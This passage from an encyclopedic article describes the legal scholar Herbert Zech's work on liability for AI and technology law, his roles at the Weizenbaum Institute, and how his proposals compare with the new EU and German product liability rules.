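| Other liability of operators | Fault-based, with adapted duties and rules of proof | Presumed fault for all digital systems, which the operator can rebut |
| Development risks | Strict liability should cover them | EU product liability should cover them for digital products |

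The section also recommended that the EU clarify that its product liability directive applies to software.

The main difference is that, under the resolutions, the private owner of a sufficiently dangerous machine would have to pay even if the owner could do nothing to prevent the accident. This protects victims as car keepers' liability does, but it departs from Zech's principle that liability should follow risk control. For presumed fault, the section used the rule on employers as one of its models and referred to the system's "misconduct". This resembles Teubner's approach, although the resolution gave systems no legal status.

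Koster reported that Gerhard Wagner, who chaired the section, called the resolutions "surprisingly progressive" by the standards of the Juristentag. The Juristentag did not publish reasons for the resolutions, so it is uncertain how far Zech's opinion persuaded the voters.

It did not persuade the Arbeitsgruppe Digitaler Neustart, which confirmed its earlier position in 2023. The group saw no contradiction with the Juristentag, because the resolutions also called for separate rules for particular systems instead of one rule for all AI. The two did agree on that point, but the Juristentag wanted producers to be liable even without a defect, which the group rejected even for especially dangerous systems.

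## The Weizenbaum Institute and his work on AI since 2021

The Weizenbaum Institute, where Zech has been a director since April 2019, studies how digital technology changes society. It is named after Joseph Weizenbaum (1923–2008), a German-American computer pioneer who became a critic of how people used computers. Four universities in Berlin, the University of Potsdam, the Berlin Social Science Center and a Fraunhofer institute for communication systems support it.

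According to the Weizenbaum Institute, it opened in 2017 and receives its funding from the federal research ministry and the State of Berlin. Fundit's *Weizenbaum Institute for the Networked Society*, an entry in a funding directory, puts the first federal grant at €50 million over five years. Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin's *Weizenbaum Institute for the Networked Society* describes the present period as a second establishment phase, after which the institute hopes to obtain institutional funding.

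### Metzger's successor on the board

Humboldt University's first director at the institute was Axel Metzger, a scholar of intellectual property, who stepped down with two other founding directors in spring 2019. The board then grew from three members to seven so that each partner had a seat, and Humboldt University sent Zech. He did not take over Metzger's professorship. Metzger has held a separate chair at the university since 2014 and is still an associated researcher at the institute. Zech was also managing director of the enlarged board when it began work, according to the Weizenbaum-Institut's *Jahresbericht 2018/2019* (2019).

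He no longer has that job. A four-person managing board led by Christoph Neuberger runs the institute, according to an organisation chart from the Weizenbaum-Institut (2025). Zech remains one of the seven directors, who advise the board and help plan the research.

He also heads one of the institute's 16 research groups with Simon Schrör. The group studies how institutions apply general rules to people in the digital world, according to the Weizenbaum Institute's *Norm Setting and Decision Processes*. If a video platform deletes a film, for example, an algorithm may decide first, an employee may review that decision, and an arbitration body or a court may make the final decision. The group studies how such procedures work and whether they are fair. Its topics include autonomous systems. In April 2025 the institute announced an open-access book series on the same subject, edited by Schrör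 and Zech.

Zech also chairs the expert committee for data law of GRUR, the German association for intellectual property law, and sits on the executive board of the DGRI, the German society for law and informatics, according to the Weizenbaum Institute's *Prof. Dr. Herbert Zech*.

### How technology changes the law

In 2021 Zech and Bijan Fateh-Moghadam, a legal scholar in Basel, published *Transformative Technologien*, a volume based mainly on a lecture series there. Their introduction (Fateh-Moghadam and Zech 2021) defines a transformative technology as one whose effects are uncertain, whose effects people disagree about how to judge, and which can change the values by which people judge it. Their examples include the clock, which led people in the late Middle Ages to organise time differently, and, more recently, gene editing and AI.

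Such a technology can affect the law in four ways. It can change how people see themselves, as the atomic bomb did when it enabled humanity to destroy itself. It can become a medium for law, as printing did by allowing lawyers to archive court decisions and comment on them. It can take over the law's function, for example if cars cannot exceed the speed limit and speeding fines become unnecessary. It can also change the facts that lawmakers assumed when they wrote a rule. A traffic law written for human drivers may need to be reinterpreted or amended once cars drive themselves.

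Fateh-Moghadam and Zech thought this last effect probably caused most of the current pressure for reform. They were more worried about technology that replaces law, because private companies could then control behaviour without democratic approval.

They also argued that law usually adapts step by step, and that digital technology does not replace established forms of liability with completely new ones. They cited Zech's 2020 opinion for private law. His strict liability proposals support the argument because they extend a familiar kind of rule, but his proposal for AI accident insurance fits less well because it would have replaced liability.

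Zech's *Einführung in das Technikrecht* (2021) is an open-access introduction to technology law. According to *Aktuelles*, the news page of his chair at Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin, it organizes the law by its aims, starting from a technology's opportunities and risks. This approach presents patent law and liability law, which students usually learn separately, as two ways of steering the same invention. The main difficulty is that lawmakers must often act before anyone knows what a new technology can do.

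Zech ends the book by asking whether technology law is a legal field in its own right. His definition makes this hard to answer, because many rules influence technology without being about it. A tax on electricity, for instance, affects how many data centres companies build.

Around the same time he defended patents in the journal of the ifo Institute, an economic research institute in Munich. He argued that they make innovation worthwhile where development is expensive and imitation is easy. He had made the same argument for nanotechnology patents in 2009.

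### Filters on platforms

In 2021 Zech also commented on the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, while it was still a proposal. His article for Verfassungsblog, a website on constitutional law, discussed general and specific monitoring obligations and examined automated filters from the perspective of private law.

EU law prohibits governments from requiring platforms to monitor everything their users post, but courts may order a platform to remove particular unlawful content. In 2019, in a case about a Facebook post insulting an Austrian politician, the EU's Court of Justice held that a court could also order Facebook to remove posts with essentially the same message, if the company could find them with automated tools and did not have to make its own legal assessment.

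A filter has to check every post to find the few that match, so a specific duty can lead to something very close to general monitoring.

The distinction in Zech's thesis between signs and meaning helps explain why some filters work better than others. An exact copy of a file can be found by comparing signs alone, but finding an equivalent insult requires understanding what a post means, because the same words could be an insult, a news report about the insult or a joke about it. Language models can now do much of this interpretation, but they still make mistakes, so users whose lawful posts are removed need a way to challenge the decision.

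### From owning data to getting access

In June 2023 the Weizenbaum Institute, Humboldt University and a research centre for intellectual property law held a workshop on the Data Act, on which the EU had just reached political agreement. Zech and Andreas Sattler, a legal scholar in Karlsruhe, published the contributions as *The Data Act: First Assessments*. The other contributors included Metzger and Andreas Wiebe, from whom Zech had borrowed the title of his thesis.

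The Data Act gives people who use a connected device access to the data it generates and lets them have it sent to another company. A farmer can therefore obtain a combine harvester's readings and pass them to an independent repair shop. This is more useful to the farmer than the exclusive right that Zech considered in 2015.

The volume's central claim is that the Data Act conflicts with other areas of law and that the EU's Court of Justice will have to resolve most of these conflicts. For example, the harvester's manufacturer might argue that the readings reveal a trade secret. If the readings also show when a particular employee was driving, data protection law applies too.

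### Small teams with a large impact

*Regulating AI: A Matrix for Gauging Impact and its Legal Implementation* (2024) is a paper by Zech, Maurice Chiodo, Henning Grosse Ruse-Khan, Dennis Müller and Lea Ossmann-Magiera. It defines regulation broadly as any state intervention that directly or indirectly affects how people develop and use AI. This definition includes liability law, since the prospect of paying damages can change what a company builds.

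The paper proposes that regulators consider an AI system's impact separately from the size of the team behind it. Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin summarises the two factors as "Big/Small AI Impact" and "Big/Small AI Teams". A large company may build a program that only sorts its own invoices, while three people may release a model that millions use.

The distinction is useful because many legal tools work only on one kind of team. A large company can employ lawyers, document its tests and pay compensation. A team of three may be unable to do any of this, even if its system causes serious damage. The compulsory insurance Zech proposed in 2020 would be hard to apply to such a team, because an insurer may know too little about a new team to set a sensible premium.

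### Model collapse and human-made data

Zech then worked on AI training data with a larger group that included Chiodo, John Burden and the competition lawyer Rupprecht Podszun. Their first paper examined legal access to human-generated data and other "essential inputs" for training. The second, *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data*, appeared in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology Digest in 2025.

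Model collapse is a loss of quality that can occur when developers train AI models on the output of earlier models. A model learns from a sample, and rare things may be missing from that sample. Suppose that 1% of human texts contain a certain dialect word, and that a model reproduces this rate perfectly. If developers train the next model on 100 texts written by the first, the chance that none of them contains the word is

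0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

If the word is missing, the second model cannot learn it, and neither can a third model trained only on the second one's texts. Real training sets are far larger, but they also contain far rarer things. Errors can build up in the same way, because each model learns the previous one's mistakes as facts.

Developers can largely prevent collapse by keeping enough human data in each round of training, and they can also check generated data before using them. Collapse is therefore mainly a problem for developers who cannot obtain human data or cannot tell them apart from generated data.

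A right to uncontaminated data would have to deal with both difficulties. Texts written before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 are mostly human, but they contain nothing about later events. Somebody would need to record where newer texts came from or label the output of AI systems. Lawmakers would also have to decide who must provide the data. Companies that copied large parts of the internet early have a stock of mostly human text that newcomers cannot easily collect today. Sharing it could help competition, but the stock includes copyrighted works and personal information, and the writers may not want anyone to train AI on their texts.

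Unlike the data producer's right that Zech had considered in Basel, a right to human-made data would help people who do not have them.

### What became law

The EU replaced its product liability directive in October 2024 and gave member states until 9 December 2026 to apply the new rules. The Bundestag, Germany's parliament, scheduled its vote on the German act for 8 October 2026 (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*) and passed the act that week. It takes effect on 9 December (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Products put on the market before that date remain under the old rules.

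In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive along with the new product liability rules. The directive would have kept fault-based liability but made it easier for victims to obtain evidence and prove that a breach of duty had caused their injury. The proposal also provided for a later review of whether operators needed strict liability and insurance, both of which Zech had recommended. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and it did so later that year.

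The table compares his 2020 proposals with the new product liability rules.

| Zech's proposal | New rules | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Courts should make proof easier for victims | Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or causation in some cases | Adopted for product liability |
| Strict liability of producers for certain digital systems, even without a defect | Producers are liable only for defective products | Not adopted |
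| Strict liability of professional operators | The directive contains no such rule | Not adopted |
| Liability for development risks | The directive keeps the producer's defence, but member states may exclude it for certain types of product | Not adopted as a general EU rule |
| Compulsory insurance or proof of funds | The directive requires neither | Not adopted |
| A maximum amount of liability | The German bill removed the previous maximum | The opposite |
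| AI accident insurance in place of liability | Member states may set up compensation schemes for victims who cannot recover from anyone liable | Not adopted |

The first row shows agreement but doesn't establish influence. At a hearing in April 2026, the chair of the Bundestag's legal affairs committee introduced the bill as a way of implementing the EU directive, according to the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 31* (2026). The seven experts at the hearing included Gerhard Wagner, who had chaired the Juristentag's civil law section in 2022, but not Zech.

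The new rules go further than Zech's proposals in one respect. He would have limited strict liability to systems that directly control hardware, but product liability now covers all software. A hospital patient could therefore have a claim if a defective program recommended the wrong dose of a medicine. The rules exempt open-source software developed or provided outside a business. The mere content of a digital file, such as an e-book, does not count as a product, as BVMed's *Reform des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a presentation for the medical technology industry, explains.

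The requirement of a defect still makes a large difference. In the earlier delivery-robot example, an injured pedestrian would get nothing under product liability if the robots were as safe as people were entitled to expect.

### Learning after the sale

The directive does require courts, when deciding whether a product is defective, to consider the effect of its ability to learn or acquire new features after the sale. This partly addresses Zech's concern that victims could hardly ever prove a training error in a system that keeps learning.

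Producers can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after they put the product on the market. Under the new directive, they cannot do so if the defect comes from software or a missing safety update that was within their control. The Bundesrat, which represents the German states, objected that the bill left out this condition and would make producers liable in too many cases. Zech had also based his proposals on control, but so had the European Parliament's 2020 draft, and the similarity does not show where the idea came from.

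Control also affects the defence for development risks, which now depends on what scientists could discover while the producer still controlled the product, as well as when it was first sold. A carmaker that continues to update its cars therefore cannot rely solely on the state of knowledge at the time of sale. This brings the law somewhat closer to Zech's position, though the victim still bears the loss if nobody could have discovered the danger during that whole period.

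The law has also partly improved for harm that appears late. In 2013 Zech left the question of long-term damage to later legislation. According to BVMed, victims will now be able to claim for such damage to their health for up to 25 years.

### Evidence and trade secrets

Much of the Bundestag hearing was about proof. Rupert Bellinghausen, a lawyer who represents companies, supported easier rules of proof for AI because consumers cannot look inside it. He was more worried about other products. He argued that if an artificial hip fails in a patient who runs marathons, the manufacturer may find it very hard to disprove a presumed defect.

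Julian Kulaga, from the German Chamber of Industry and Commerce, worried that the bill would put trade secrets at risk. Under the bill, a court could presume that a product was defective if its manufacturer refused to disclose relevant evidence. Kulaga warned that a competitor could secretly finance a lawsuit to obtain algorithms or source code. The bill limited disclosure to what was necessary and proportionate, and allowed fines of up to €100,000 for misusing the secrets, but he considered this insufficient because some secrets are worth much more.

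Zech's strict liability would have avoided part of this dispute, because victims who do not have to prove a defect have less need to see the source code. However, manufacturers would also have to pay for accidents caused by non-defective products, which many companies would probably consider worse than disclosing documents.

### Faulty data under the new rules

The new rules would help some victims of faulty data. For example, a delivery robot might hit a cyclist because a live traffic service wrongly reported that the road was clear. The directive treats a digital service as a component if the product needs it to perform one of its functions, and gives traffic data for a navigation system as an example. If the robot's manufacturer built the service into the robot and the service was defective, the cyclist could have a claim against both the manufacturer and the service provider.

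Her position would be much weaker if the false report came from a passing car unconnected to the manufacturer. The robot might be defective if it should have checked the report. Otherwise she would have to identify the sender and prove fault, without the help the AI Liability Directive would have offered. If nobody could trace the message, she would probably receive nothing unless Germany had set up a compensation scheme for such cases. Zech's accident insurance would still have paid her.
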